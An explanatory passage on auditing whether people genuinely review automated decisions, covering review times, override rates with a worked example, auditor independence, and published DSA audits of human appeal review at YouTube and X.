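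Review times can mislead even when they are recorded accurately. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, took highly standardised processing times at TikTok and X as a sign of large-scale automated decisions. That suspicion is reasonable, but a platform could produce the same pattern by releasing human decisions in batches at fixed times. Cigna's disputed average review time of 1.2 seconds would be harder to explain innocently, because nobody can read a medical file that fast.

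Reviewers' override rates can differ by chance. If two doctors each override 2% of cases in the long run, one could easily record one override in 200 cases while the other records seven. Identical reasons are more worrying when they include facts that should vary from patient to patient. The AICPA's peer reviewers similarly look for identical tests in SOC 2 reports on different companies.

Override rates are especially easy to misread. Suppose two insurers each review 10,000 refusals and override 100 of them:

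| | Accurate system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 90 | 80 |
| Right outputs wrongly changed | 10 | 20 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 940 |

The two insurers have identical override rates, but the second ends up with 47 times as many errors as the first. An auditor could tell them apart by redoing 100 randomly chosen cases from each. The sample would probably contain no errors at the first insurer and about nine at the second.

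*Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes the firmer view that a person who never overrides a system with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is too strong for short periods. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who sees 100 cases has about a 61% chance of meeting no errors. After 10,000 cases without an override, it would be hard to avoid concluding that the person is not reviewing.

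A high override rate does not prove good oversight either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such figures with a close reading of individual cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also suggests checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. If Menon overrode 100 refusals but a manager reinstated 95 of them, his override rate would greatly exaggerate his authority.

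### Who does the testing

The insurer's internal auditors know its systems and can run seeded tests throughout the year, but the insurer pays their salaries. An outside auditor who wants to rely on their work must first assess their competence and objectivity. Under the PCAOB's standard, high competence does not make up for low objectivity. Internal auditors who report to the head of claims, for example, would have a reason to be lenient with that department.

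The outside auditor should also repeat some of the internal auditors' tests. The PCAOB alert describes an audit firm that relied on such tests of controls over revenue without repeating any of them. There was no documentation of what the internal auditors had done.

Outside auditors are more independent, but the client usually chooses and pays them. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that the social media company X replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO after FTI gave relatively critical opinions. Other auditors may conclude that X switched because of the criticism, though the timing doesn't prove it. Outside auditors also need the original files, the power to choose cases and plant errors, and a chance to speak to reviewers without their manager present.

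Regulators don't depend on the company for fees and can often demand records, but they may still miss a problem if they wait for complaints. The Federation of American Scientists memo on Medicaid notes that civil rights enforcement in the United States relies largely on individual complaints, while harm from algorithms often appears only as a statistical pattern across many people. A regulator that redid a random sample of refusals could find such a pattern.

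### Published audits of human review

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced some of the few public audits of human review. It requires very large online platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and publish the report. One audited rule, Article 20(6), covers users' complaints about a platform's decisions, such as removing a video. The platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on these complaints and may not make them solely by automated means.

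EY's *2024 Google Ireland Limited DSA Audit Report* (2024) gives YouTube a positive conclusion on this rule. EY asked managers about the process, walked through it, read the internal policy and examined a sample of appeals. It concluded that qualified staff had supervised the appeals after looking at the reviewers' job titles or descriptions and their teams. A job title shows whom YouTube assigned to an appeal, but not whether that person watched the video. In a separate test, EY concluded that YouTube had handled a sample of complaints diligently, though the report does not explain how EY judged diligence.

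EY treated an error rate above 5% as material, so YouTube could have passed even if software alone had decided 4% of appeals, unless EY had considered those failures serious for some other reason.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) also reaches a positive conclusion on Article 20(6). BDO asked X about the process, inspected material from its complaint system, and concluded that a qualified member of staff had made each decision. The description of the test does not explain how BDO could tell whether staff had considered a case or only clicked a button. Neither BDO nor EY mentions redoing the decisions or planting errors, so their positive conclusions are weak evidence that reviewers used their own judgement. HateAid's suspicion about X does not necessarily contradict BDO's conclusion, because a platform could automate its first decisions and have people handle the complaints.

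FTI was more candid about a gap in the evidence in its earlier audit, which X (2024) published. It found no information about human review for content moderation, apart from the review of reports users submitted through the help centre. FTI did not count this as a failure, but suggested that X could be more open about how it moderates reported content.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) criticises most of the first reports for limited testing and for relying on the platforms' own definitions of what the law requires. Large accounting firms also declined to assess several obligations because the European Commission was investigating the platforms' compliance with them. FTI had audited X's handling of systemic risks despite such an investigation, but BDO left ten obligations untested because they were under investigation. EY's 2025 audit of Google Play, which Google published,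 found that the service had broken some of the rules, but expressly gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the service's algorithms.

Holznagel would like auditors to test platforms more actively, for instance by submitting many reports of illegal content and observing how the platforms respond, as evaluators did under an earlier German law. Auditors could test human review of appeals similarly. A platform could deliberately remove harmless test videos, and the auditor could appeal each removal and count how many the reviewers restored.
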